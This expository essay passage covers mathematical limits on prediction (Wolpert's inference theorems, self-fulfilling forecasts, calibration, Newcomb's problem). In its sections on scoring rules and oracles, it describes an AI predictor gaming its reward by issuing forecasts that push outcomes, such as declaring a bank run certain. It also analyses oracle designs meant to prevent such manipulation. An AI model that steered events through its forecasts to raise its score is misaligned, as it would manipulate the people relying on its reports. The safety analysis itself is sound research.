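The theorem rules out guaranteed success for both devices, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose two separate coin tosses decide which questions Ruth and Sam get about each other. Half the time, both get the "yes" question or both get the "no" question, and they can both be right. The other half of the time, they get different questions and exactly one of them is right. They therefore average at most 1.5 right answers out of 2, so their accuracy rates can't both exceed 75 per cent. If Ruth is always right, Sam can be right at most half the time.

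Wolpert expresses this limit with a scale on which 0 is as good as a coin toss and 1 is always right. If the two set-ups are statistically independent and each has two equally likely values, the devices' accuracies satisfy

ε₁ × ε₂ ≤ 1/4.

A device that is right 75 per cent of the time has an accuracy of 1/2, so two such devices reach the limit exactly. The formula resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in that both limit a product, but Wolpert acknowledges that his theory has no measure of distance or time and so can't yet express a counterpart to that principle.

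Distinguishable devices can do much better when some combinations of questions are rare. Suppose Ruth and Sam both get the "yes" question 94 per cent of the time, and each of the other three combinations comes up 2 per cent of the time. They give the same answer when they both get the "yes" question and different answers otherwise. Ruth is then always right about the "no" question. She gets the "yes" question 96 per cent of the time and is right in 94 of those 96 cases, or about 98 per cent of them. The same is true of Sam. Wolpert constructs a case of this kind and shows that making the rare combinations rarer can bring both accuracies arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

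Independent predictors can therefore forecast each other very reliably if they seldom face conflicting questions. The theorem is a serious obstacle only if the predictors must never be wrong, or if somebody chooses the questions to make one of them fail.

### Strong inference

Weak inference is about one quantity, while what Wolpert calls strong inference is about what another device would conclude from any possible input. The first device strongly infers the second if, for every set-up x₂ and each of the two questions about Y₂, the first has a set-up that guarantees both that X₂ = x₂ and that Y₁ is the right answer. Strong inference is similar to one computer being able to run any program written for another.

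The first device has to force a set-up on the second, but this need not involve any unusual interference. Suppose somebody types the same data into an old weather program and a new one to check whether the new one can reproduce the old one's conclusions. The data in the old program can count as part of the new device's set-up, which then fixes what the old program works on.

No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. Suppose they could, and let p be a set-up of the first device that guarantees that the devices' conclusions, Y₁ and Y₂, are the same. The second device must then have a set-up q that forces the first into p while guaranteeing Y₂ = not-Y₁. In any history with q, the conclusions would have to be both the same and different. Strong inference guarantees that q forces p, so the proof doesn't need to assume separately that p and q can occur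 together.

The devices in the four-history world can't strongly infer each other. The first device can force the second into a′ only by having set-up a, which guarantees that their conclusions agree, so it can't force a′ and also guarantee that they differ.

If one device strongly infers a second, and the second strongly infers a third, then the first strongly infers the third. Devices can't strongly infer each other in a circle, because each would then strongly infer itself, which is impossible. Wolpert calls a device universal if it strongly infers every other device in its world and weakly infers every other quantity on a chosen list. A world can contain at most one universal device, since two would have to strongly infer each other. Wolpert jokingly calls this result a "monotheism theorem".

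Even a universal device can't infer its own conclusion, so it is universal only if the list excludes that conclusion. It can infer the conclusion of each other device separately, but it may be unable to infer all of them at once. Since a computer today and the same computer tomorrow count as two devices, no computer can be universal at more than one time.

Live Science's *Why There Can't Be a Theory of Everything* reports the results on strong inference, but those results don't justify its title. A theory of everything would be a complete statement of the laws of physics. A device could store that statement and still be unable to infer its own conclusion, so the theorems give no reason to think the laws are impossible to discover.

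### Whether the theorem refutes Laplace

Wolpert claims his results show "in a limited sense" that Laplace was wrong to think that someone with enough knowledge of the present could predict the future without error. One objection is that weak inference is a worst-case standard. Wolpert compares it to letting a malicious demon choose the question. A device that is right about a million questions and wrong about one fails this standard, as does a device that is wrong about all of them.

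The objection is fair if someone uses the theorem to argue that prediction is generally unreliable, but it doesn't defend Laplace's idea of an intelligence that is supposed to be right about everything.

Another objection is that the theorem leaves much room for prediction. Wolpert proves that, except in very small worlds, for any quantity there is some device that infers it. There is also a device that infers any given collection of quantities, if they all vary within some smaller part W of the possible histories. This is weak support for Laplace, because the device used in the proof gives little information. It concludes "no" throughout W, and each history in W has its own set-up. To answer "Is the quantity γ?", one picks the set-up of a history in W where the quantity isn't γ, so "no" is correct.

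Such a device could "infer" the colour of the sky by only ever saying which colour it isn't. Wolpert therefore introduces a stricter standard called physical knowledge. To know that the sky is blue, a device must also be able to answer "yes" when asked whether the sky is blue and "no" when asked about another colour. Both impossibility theorems about weak inference also apply to this standard, but the easy proof that devices exist does not. Clairaut's forecast of Halley's comet is better evidence that prediction is possible from inside the world, and it is consistent with the theorems.

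The theorems also apply only to devices whose set-ups and conclusions are part of the world's history. They rule out an embedded predictor that is right about everything. The lamp box example already ruled out such a predictor if it has to reveal its forecasts, and Wolpert's proof extends this to one that keeps every forecast secret. Laplace's description allows his intelligence to be outside the world, in which case the theorems don't apply to it, because its conclusions aren't events in U.

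### The theorem and the physical argument

A separate, physical argument against perfect prediction comes from the problem Popper's one-way membrane was meant to solve. If a predictor and an agent interact fully in both directions, the predictor cannot shield its work from the agent.

The theorem that two distinguishable devices can't both infer each other doesn't involve influence or causation. Wolpert notes that a device and what it infers can be closely coupled, completely isolated or even the same system. The physical argument, however, depends on the strength of an influence, which can be too weak to change a vote.

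Suppose two forecasters, Ruth on Earth and Sam on Mars, are ten light-minutes apart. At noon, each tosses a coin to choose a question about the other's answer, and both answer at 12:05. Nothing that either does after noon can reach the other in time, so neither can interfere with the other's work. The physical argument therefore raises no difficulty, but the theorem still implies that they can't both be guaranteed to be right.

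If Ruth can wait until 12:30 to answer, she can receive a signal that Sam sent with his answer at 12:05 and always be right about it. The theorem implies that at least one of them must be fallible, and here it is Sam, because Ruth answers after learning his answer. If his question is "Will Ruth's answer be yes?" and hers is "Was Sam's answer no?", she reads his answer and truthfully gives the opposite one, so his prediction is wrong even though she has no wish to defy him.

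The theorem's main assumption, that the two devices are distinguishable, also depends on physics, because mathematics alone can't settle which histories are possible. Ruth and Sam's coins share a distant past, so the laws and the starting state of the world could conceivably always prevent the coins from selecting conflicting questions. But nobody has a reason to expect this of two ordinary coins, and a person who hopes to build two infallible predictors would need such a reason.

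Interaction between the two devices could provide the missing link, as the operator's lever does for the lamp box, but then choosing one device's question restricts the choice of the other's. If the designers cut the link so that both questions can be chosen freely, the theorem applies again and at least one of the devices can fail.

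## When a prediction can allow for its own effect

A predictor that can't hide its forecast from the agent may still be able to choose one that will be true after the agent reacts to it. If f(P) is what the agent does when the forecast is P, the predictor looks for a fixed point, a forecast that satisfies P = f(P).

A prediction can easily allow for its own effect if the agent always does what is predicted, since every prediction is then a fixed point. For example, if a man wears whatever colour his horoscope predicts he will wear, the prediction will always be right.

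The reader of Goldman's "book of life" may not do what it predicts. The entry that describes him reading it is true because he reads it. But an entry predicting that he will order soup for lunch is correct only if he still orders soup after reading it.

Rummens and Cuypers object that a book whose every entry stays true after the agent reads it would require a lucky starting state of the world. Suppose the book has 100 entries, each about a choice between two options, and the reader's response to each is equally likely to be any of the four wirings of the lamp box. Three of the four have a fixed point, so the chance that a correct book is possible is 0.75¹⁰⁰, or about one in three trillion. The chance is much higher for a reader whose choices seldom depend on what the book says, but it falls to zero if he always does the opposite of what the book says for even one choice.

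Some situations guarantee a fixed point. Ismael mentions a similar finding about time travel by Frank Arntzenius and Tim Maudlin, that under certain conditions a consistent story exists without convenient accidents. She adds that contrary devices don't generally meet those conditions. For public forecasts, continuity helps guarantee a fixed point.

### Election forecasts that stay true

Published polls can change elections, because some voters join the side that is ahead and others rally to the side that is behind. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that such reactions make correct public forecasts of social events impossible. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by proving that a correct public forecast exists if people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast (recounted in Heitzig 2026, *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued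 Oracles Via Lattice Theory*).

Suppose a pollster forecasts that a candidate will get a share p of the vote, and that she gets f(p) once the forecast is public. If f is continuous, a small change in the forecast makes only a small change in the result. The difference f(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1, because a vote share must lie between 0 and 1. A continuous quantity can't change sign without passing through zero, so f(p) = p for at least one forecast. For three or more candidates, the proof uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which implies, for example, that any continuous map from a solid triangle to itself leaves at least one point where it was.

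For example, suppose that

f(p) = 0.4 + 0.3p.

If the pollster publishes 50 per cent, the candidate gets 55 per cent. If the pollster corrects the forecast to 55 per cent before publishing it, the candidate gets 56.5 per cent, so one correction isn't enough. Solving p = 0.4 + 0.3p gives p = 0.4/0.7, or about 0.571. A published forecast of 57.1 per cent comes true even though it wins the candidate some of her votes. The pollster can also find this number by repeating the correction in private, since each step cuts the error to 30 per cent of its previous size.

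The method also works when voters react against the forecast. If f(p) = 0.7 − 0.3p, a higher forecast lowers the candidate's vote, but a forecast of about 53.8 per cent is still correct.

The harder problem is finding out what f is. Heitzig lists this among his open questions, because only a published forecast can be compared with a result. Each election therefore shows only one point of f, and the rest must be guessed. A pollster who thinks the influence is 0.2 when it is 0.3 will solve p = 0.4 + 0.2p, publish 50 per cent and miss by five points.

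### Probabilities for a contrary agent

A forecast can be correct even for a contrary agent if the agent's response varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose an agent acts with probability 1 − p after hearing that it will act with probability p. The forecast is correct only when p = 1 − p, so it must be 50 per cent. As with Scriven's percentages, this forecast is no better than tossing a coin.

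No such forecast exists for Bob, the rebellious test subject, because his f(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is 0.5 or higher. At 0.5, the function jumps from above p to below it without ever equaling it.

A group of people like Bob can be easier to forecast than Bob alone. Suppose each of 1,000 voters supports a proposal unless its forecast share of the vote exceeds a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Each voter's support ends abruptly once the forecast passes their limit, but if the forecast share is p, the share who support the proposal is very close to 1 − p, so a forecast of 50 per cent comes true.

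Continuity does not guarantee an accurate forecast if the predictor can use only a few forecasts. Suppose f(p) = 1 − p and a pollster can announce only 40 or 60 per cent. Announcing 40 leads to a result of 60, and announcing 60 leads to a result of 40, so both forecasts are wrong. The lamp box has the same kind of restriction because it has only two buttons.

In a deterministic world, the forecast of 50 per cent also depends on the predictor's ignorance. The agent might produce its probability of 1 − p by drawing a random number between 0 and 1 and acting if it exceeds p. A predictor that knows the number will be 0.7 can tell that the agent will act after any forecast below 70 per cent and refuse after any other. The response function then jumps as abruptly as Bob's, so this extra knowledge removes the fixed point, and no forecast matches what the predictor expects to happen.

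### Calibration against an adversary

A forecaster who can't get every forecast right may settle for being right on average. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30 per cent probability happen about 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. If Bob sees each forecast before acting, he can prevent even this by never acting after hearing "60 per cent" and always acting after hearing "40 per cent".

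Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who chooses partly at random can become calibrated in the long run against any adversary. The adversary may know the method and all the earlier forecasts, but must choose each outcome before seeing the result of that round's random draw.

A simplified version of the method shows why this works. The forecaster uses only whole percentages and keeps a record for each. The event can't have happened too rarely after forecasts of 0 per cent, or too often after forecasts of 100 per cent. So if no percentage has a perfect record, there must be two neighbours, say 49 and 50, where the event has happened too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If the event happens, the record gets worse if the forecast was 49 and improves if it was 50.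 If the event doesn't happen, the reverse is true. With suitable odds of picking each forecast, the two effects nearly cancel on average whatever the adversary does, and over many rounds the forecasts become calibrated to within about a percentage point.

The theorem doesn't rescue a predictor that must reveal its forecast. The lamp box reads the number that the forecaster has actually drawn, so it can defy a random forecast as easily as any other. The forecaster needs some separation, at least until the adversary has chosen. (Randomness has a related use in reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that let agents predict one another.)

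Calibration is also a weak standard. If it rains every second day, a forecaster who always says "50 per cent" is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who alternates correctly between 0 and 100 per cent, although only the second predicts which days will be wet. Foster and Vohra's method uses no information about the weather or the adversary beyond the past record, so a forecaster can pass the test without understanding what they forecast.

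### When several forecasts would come true

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank. Its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes p, the probability of a run becomes

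f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The second term is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so those are the fixed points. If the newspaper publishes 10 per cent, the bank will probably survive, and if it publishes 90 per cent, the bank will probably fail. Both forecasts are accurate, so accuracy can't settle which one to publish, and whoever chooses largely decides whether the bank fails.

The election example has only one fixed point because the result always changes by less than the forecast does. In the bank example, the probability of a run changes by more than the forecast does when p is near 0.6, so there can be several fixed points.

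In the extreme case, an answer makes itself true, as when someone asks Ismael's oracle what answer it is about to display. She thinks decisions work the same way. Other people have to work out from evidence what you will decide, but any answer you settle on is correct, because settling on it is deciding. She uses this to explain a contrast that interested the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, between "I'm going to be sick", which is a prediction, and "I'm going to go for a walk", which expresses an intention.

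Heitzig accepts that a forecast influences people, since they consult an oracle in order to act on its answer, but he wants to take away the oracle's choice between true answers. In his example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if she heard it and acted on it. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. The set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result if she narrowed it down in any way and acted on what was left. The oracle reports the smallest set that meets this condition.

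If the oracle may report only intervals, its answer is often simple. Heitzig assumes that the agent's chance of success changes continuously with the forecast, that a higher forecast never lowers it, and that announcing an interval never leads to a result outside the range that forecasts within the interval would produce. One end of the interval is then the agent's chance of success if the oracle says nothing. The other is the fixed point reached by starting from that chance and repeatedly correcting the forecast for its own effect. If the agent's chance would be 0.4 without a forecast and the corrections lead to 0.1, the oracle answers "between 0.1 and 0.4".

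This rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it omits 0.8 and 0.9, which would have been just as true. Heitzig also offers a version that includes every fixed point, but the resulting interval, from 0.1 to 0.9, gives the founder very little information. He leaves open which version is better, so people still have to choose a rule for the oracle to follow.

### What scoring rules reward

Designers might expect a predictor to find a fixed point if they reward it for accuracy. The usual reward is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected score when they report the probability they believe. One such rule, the quadratic score, gives a forecaster who reports p a score of 1 − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 1 − p² if it doesn't. If the event has a fixed probability q, the average score is highest at p = q.

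Oesterheld and colleagues show that this guarantee fails when the forecast affects the event. In the election example, let p be the probability that the candidate wins instead of her share of the vote, with the same response function, 0.4 + 0.3p. Putting this in place of q gives an average score of

0.6 + 0.5p − 0.4p².

The average score is highest at p = 0.625, which isn't the fixed point. If the forecaster announces 62.5 per cent, the candidate's chance of winning is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.625 = 0.5875. The forecaster therefore scores highest by announcing 62.5 per cent while expecting 58.75 per cent. The average score is then about 0.7563, compared with 0.7551 for the honest forecast of 57.1 per cent.

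The gain is small, but it comes from a general feature of scoring rules. A forecaster can raise the quadratic score by moving the report closer to the true probability, or by moving the true probability closer to 0 or 1, where outcomes are easier to predict. The post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* compares the forecaster to a trader who has bought many securities that pay out if an event happens. The trader may buy a few more at a loss if doing so makes the event more likely.

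The bank example shows what this incentive can lead to. Under the quadratic score, honest forecasts of a 10 or 90 per cent chance of a run both earn 0.91 on average, so the predictor has no incentive to choose the one that makes the bank likely to survive. The highest-scoring report is that a run is certain, which raises the probability of a run to 94.6 per cent and earns 0.946 on average.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response function whose only fixed point scores worse than some other report. Under fairly mild assumptions about how response functions vary, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point. When an event has only two outcomes and the designers know a limit on the forecast's influence, they can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But any such rule rewards accuracy vastly more at some probabilities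 than at others. It might pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

These results concern a predictor that takes its own influence into account when it maximises its score. Designers can instead train it to match the results of its previous forecast, treating those results as given. Each new forecast is then f of the last one, as in the pollster's private corrections. If the forecasts converge, they converge to a fixed point. For the bank, forecasts that start at 55 per cent fall to 10 per cent, and forecasts that start at 65 per cent rise to 90 per cent. The outcome depends on the first forecast, even if the predictor has no preference between the two.

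*Predictors as Agents* shows how easily the two kinds of training can be confused. It argued that a powerful predictor would output whichever fixed point it scored best on, but its author later retracted the argument. Suppose a predictor gives one self-fulfilling forecast 70 per cent of the time and another 30 per cent. The data it learns from will then contain the two outcomes in the same proportions, so training doesn't shift it towards the forecast with the better score. The author still expects a bias towards fixed points that are simpler for the predictor to learn.

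### Research on performative prediction

Researchers call a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts. For instance, a lender that forecasts a high risk of default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the topic to machine learning in 2020. They distinguished a performatively optimal model, which gets the best results once its own influence is counted, from a performatively stable one, which best fits the data that result from its use. For probability forecasts under a strictly proper score, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points. According to Heitzig, Perdomo settled in 2025 how efficiently one can find stable points.

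*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a design in which the predictor doesn't choose between fixed points. It predicts what would happen if somebody published a given forecast, and the consequences of publishing don't feed back into its training. If there are several fixed points, a separate component selects one by explicit criteria that people can audit. If there are none, that component can select a forecast with the smallest possible error. Heitzig reports one such criterion from this line of research, a preference for forecasts with a lower predicted probability of harm. For the newspaper, this would favour 10 per cent over 90, though the forecast would still affect what happens to the bank.

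### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, avoid the search for fixed points by again separating the prediction from the outcome it could affect. They propose a counterfactual oracle, which answers every question as if nobody would read the answer. On a small, random fraction of occasions, the system hides the answer from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens.

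The oracle's reward depends only on cases where its answer is erased. In those cases the answer can't influence the event, so the response function is constant and a proper scoring rule works as intended. The oracle also has nothing to gain from manipulating its readers, because it gets no reward when anyone reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea by training a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit was 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6. During training, the error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people did read. For this company, the self-consistent forecast was 10.5, the solution to F = 4.2 + 0.6F, but the design doesn't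 search for it.

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, so anyone who reads the answer knows that this assumption is false. An investor who wants to know what a company will earn has no use for a prediction of what it would have earned if nobody had read the prediction.

The objection is weaker for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want forecasts that turn out false because someone acted on them. If an oracle says that a bridge will collapse unless somebody hears of the danger, engineers can repair the bridge. The paper also proposes a variant that erases answers only in the model the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real answers.

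The original design has practical limits as well. The automatic process can score an answer only if the outcome becomes known during an erasure. To ask whether a medical treatment works, people must be ready to test it without seeing the oracle's answer. They also must not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might foresee this and forecast a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The forecast would then no longer describe what happens when nobody reads an answer.

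### A predictor with no model of itself

Another proposal leaves the forecasts public but uses a predictor that doesn't represent itself. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* describes a system that learns a detailed model of the world in which nothing is marked as "me". Users looking for a cancer cure would ask for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers one within ten years. The system would calculate the scenario and write it to a disk without representing that it was doing so. If it doesn't represent its answers as having effects, it can't choose an answer to produce those effects.

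One commenter on the proposal agrees that such a system would probably be safe but argues that nobody knows how to build one. A predictor often does better if it knows that it affects the world, so training might produce a self-model that the designers never asked for. The proposal's author had offered three examples of systems without self-models, but conceded after this criticism that one of them, an idealised predictor that searches through all computable hypotheses, wasn't a clear case.

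The system could also learn about itself from outside reports. If newspapers report that an oracle in Mexico has found a cure for cancer, the system has to model that oracle as part of the world, even if it doesn't recognise the oracle as itself. The answer to a question about the next discovery may then depend on that oracle's output. The proposed remedy is to ask only about scenarios in which the discoverers have no access to such oracles, but this makes the questions counterfactual again and exposes them to Heitzig's objection.

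A predictor with no self-knowledge at all could not aim at an effect, but the newspaper's readers would still withdraw their money after it forecast 90 per cent. If its designers kept retraining it on the results, its forecasts could settle at 90 per cent even if nothing in the system represented the feedback between its forecasts and the withdrawals.

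## What Newcomb's problem assumes about where the predictor stands

In Newcomb's problem, a player faces two boxes. One is transparent and contains 1,000 dollars, and the other is opaque. The player can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor puts 1,000,000 dollars in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing. The player knows these rules and knows that the predictor is usually right.

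| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Player takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969. Nozick wrote that nearly everybody finds the right choice obvious, but that people divide almost evenly over which choice it is. In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2010), Wolpert and Benford report that Newcomb would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being.

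### The separation in the story

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can be embedded, meaning that it belongs to the physical world and can't see the future. Neal (2026) stipulates such a predictor in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. It examines the player, makes its prediction, and fills the boxes. The player then goes into another room, with plenty of time and a pencil and paper, to think about what to do.

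The arrangement resembles the locked letter about Jacob's vote, except that a million dollars depends on the prediction. Once the predictor has filled the boxes, the player can neither change the prediction nor see it. The prediction's large effect on the world stays hidden in the opaque box until the player has chosen, so the player's response function is constant.

An opaque box doesn't stop a player from working out the prediction. Neal therefore adds the condition that nothing the player knows should change the probability that the prediction is right, given the choice. He illustrates it with a story by other philosophers about a game show whose oracle, Cassandra, is right 99 per cent of the time. One contestant is a graduate student in philosophy, which is all Cassandra asked her about. The contestant knows that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out before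 choosing that the opaque box is empty. Neal concludes that she isn't facing Newcomb's problem.

### How each side uses it

Two-boxers argue that the million is either in the box or not, and nothing the player does now can change that. In both columns of the table, taking both boxes pays 1,000 dollars more than taking one. This is the reasoning of causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects.

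One-boxers rely on the correlation between choice and prediction. Most people who take only the opaque box find a million dollars in it, while most who take both boxes find the opaque one empty. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the outcome one should expect given that one takes it, and on that basis one-boxing is much better.

*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) explains that the two sides also disagree about what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. Suppose a player takes both boxes and gets 1,000 dollars. A two-boxer thinks that if the player had taken only one box, it would still have been empty and the prediction would have been wrong. A one-boxer thinks the predictor would have foreseen that choice too, so the player would have got a million dollars.

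*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) defends one-boxing on different grounds. Under their theory, the player should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it. If the predictor forecast her choice by modelling the procedure, a different output would have meant a different prediction, even though no signal travels back to the predictor. The same kind of link let Jacob work out a sealed forecast with his own copy of the program. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to determine from observation and experiment which facts depend on a procedure's output in this way.

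### How accurate the predictor has to be

The predictor doesn't have to be perfect for the two sides to disagree. Let R be the probability that it is right, whichever choice the player makes. A one-boxer's expected winnings are

R × 1,000,000,

and a two-boxer's are

R × 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − R × 1,000,000.

The first amount is larger when R is greater than 0.5005. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, one-boxers average 900,000 dollars and two-boxers 101,000. The threshold depends on the ratio of the prizes, and would be 0.55 if the boxes contained 10 dollars and 1 dollar. The argument for two-boxing doesn't depend on R, so evidential and causal decision theorists disagree at any accuracy above the threshold.

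Wolpert's theorems rule out an embedded predictor that is right about everything, but they don't dissolve Newcomb's problem, because a predictor that is right about 51 per cent of players is enough to pose it. Nozick thought the puzzle needed near certainty, and presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 per cent of the time. Neal expects many people would still take only one.

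Neal also argues that someone with plenty of money and few scruples could stage the problem today. The predictor would sort players into groups, such as philosophy graduates, and predict each player's choice from records of what earlier members of the group had chosen. He thinks players should take both boxes in this case.

Neal sees simulating the player's thoughts in detail as the only way to make almost perfect predictions. If the simulated player is conscious and has the same experiences, a person facing the boxes can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulated one. Suppose she considers both equally likely and cares about what the real player wins. Then taking one box has a 50 per cent chance of causing the predictor to put in the million, and a 50 per cent chance of costing 1,000 dollars. Neal concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box here. The separation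 between choice and prediction fails in this case, because the simulated player chooses before the predictor fills the box.

### Whether the problem is well posed

Wolpert and Benford argue that the two sides are playing different games, and that the problem doesn't specify which one is being played. Let y be the player's choice and g the predictor's guess. Probability theory allows two ways of writing how likely each combination is:

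P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) P(g)

The one-boxer, called Fearful, assumes that the predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of its guess g given the player's choice y, and that the player controls P(y). If the predictor makes the guess match the choice, the player should take one box. The two-boxer, called Realist, assumes that the player can choose with any probabilities she likes, independently of the guess, and that the predictor controls only P(g). In that game she should take both boxes.

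Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about each choice, and the player takes one box in 50 of 100 games.

| | Guess: one box | Guess: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes one box | 45 games | 5 games |
| Player takes both | 5 games | 45 games |

The player took one box in 45 of the 50 games in which the predictor guessed "one box", but in only 5 of the 50 in which it guessed "both". Her choices are therefore not independent of the guesses, although Realist assumed they could be. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises at any accuracy above 50 per cent, unless the player always makes the same choice. They call the predictor's perfection a "red herring".

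Neal objects that their second game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is what makes the problem interesting. Two-boxers can accept that the choice and the guess are correlated and deny only that the choice causes the guess. A falling barometer is likewise correlated with a coming storm but doesn't cause it.

Wolpert and Benford also say that their analysis would be the same if the predictor made its "prediction" after the choice, or even watched the player choose. That is true of their equations, but it counts against the diagnosis. If the predictor filled the box after watching, taking one box would cause the million to be there, so a causal decision theorist would take one box. Two-boxers care about the order of events because it guarantees that the choice can't influence what is in the box, and the equations don't represent this lack of influence. Neal's objection therefore seems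 right, and the problem is a real disagreement about how to choose.

### Transparent boxes

Suppose both boxes are transparent. The player can see whether the large box contains a million dollars, so the prediction is revealed. Consider an agent that takes only the large box if it is empty, and both boxes if the large box is full.

| Prediction | Large box | What the agent does | Is the prediction right? |
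|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | full | takes both boxes | no |
| Two-boxing | empty | takes the large box only | no |

This case has the same structure as the contrary lamp box, with money in place of lamps. An agent with the opposite habit takes one box if it sees the million and both if it doesn't, so either prediction would come true. Neal finds such scenarios "not entirely coherent" because the prediction now influences the choice.

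The contrary agent remains a problem even without any claim about influence. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) points out that such an agent contradicts the purely statistical claim that 99 per cent of one-boxers find the large box full and 99 per cent of two-boxers find it empty. One philosopher avoided the problem by excluding agents with such habits. The more common solution is to change what the predictor has to predict.

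A policy is a complete rule that says what an agent does in each situation it might face. In the repaired version, the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. It therefore has to predict one part of the policy, and what it shows the agent doesn't change the policy. With a perfect predictor, the four possible policies lead to these results:

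| If the box is full | If the box is empty | Large box | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| take one | take one | full | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take both | empty | 1,000 |
| take one | take both | full | 1,000,000 |
| take both | take one | empty | 0 |

The last row shows the contrary agent. The predictor correctly predicts that this agent would take both boxes if it saw a million, so the predictor leaves the box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing.

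The repair makes the problem consistent, but the prediction is now about what the agent would do if it saw a full box, which may differ from what it will do. The predictor can work out from the agent's whole policy that the contrary agent will take one box, but it can't announce this by filling the box, because then the agent would take both. The prediction is also harder to check. When the box is empty, nobody sees what the agent would have done with a full one, so observers need other evidence, such as a test of the agent's program.

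People still disagree about how to play the repaired version. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, agents that take both boxes whatever they see average 11,000 dollars, while those that take one box when it is full and both when it is empty average 990,010. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz accepts that one-boxers usually end up richer, but thinks it is rational to take both boxes because that guarantees an extra 1,000 dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares count the one-boxers' success as evidence that their choice is rational. MacDermott and colleagues show that evidential decision theorists agree with Schwarz, because a player who can already see the money learns nothing about it from her own choice. To justify taking one box, a theory has to evaluate whole policies, ignoring what the player has seen.

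### Agents that use random numbers

An agent may also decide by tossing a coin. Nozick stipulated that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects this, but Neal finds the rule unmotivated. If the predictor can't foresee the toss, and the agent takes one box with probability p, the predictor can be right at most p or 1 − p of the time, whichever is larger.

Randomising can also reveal the prediction. In Neal's example, half the players take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half do so with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80 per cent of the time. But a player who has chosen 0.8 can infer that the predictor expected one-boxing, so she knows the million is in the opaque box before she randomises.

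The predictor can again be defined as predicting the policy, which here is the probability p of one-boxing. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a predictor that reads p and, if it is perfect, predicts one-boxing with the same probability. If the player and the predictor toss separate fair coins, they agree only half the time, so even a predictor that knows the policy perfectly predicts the action no better than chance.

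To predict the action as well, the predictor needs the agent's random bits. A computer program often generates its "random" numbers from a stored starting number, and a predictor with a copy of that number can reproduce them all. People can do something similar, though less reliably. Neal imagines someone who decides according to whether the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The result surprises her, but a predictor could look up the number and work it out.

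### When the agent can compute the predictor

If the agent can run the predictor's program before choosing, it can work out what is in the opaque box, and it could then defy the prediction. But an agent that only wants money has no reason to defy it, and its extra computing power can make it poorer.

*agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* shows how an agent can predict its predictor, using two cases in which the agent and the predictor both reason by searching for mathematical proofs. One side uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, a stronger set for mathematics in general, which can prove that everything Peano arithmetic proves is true.

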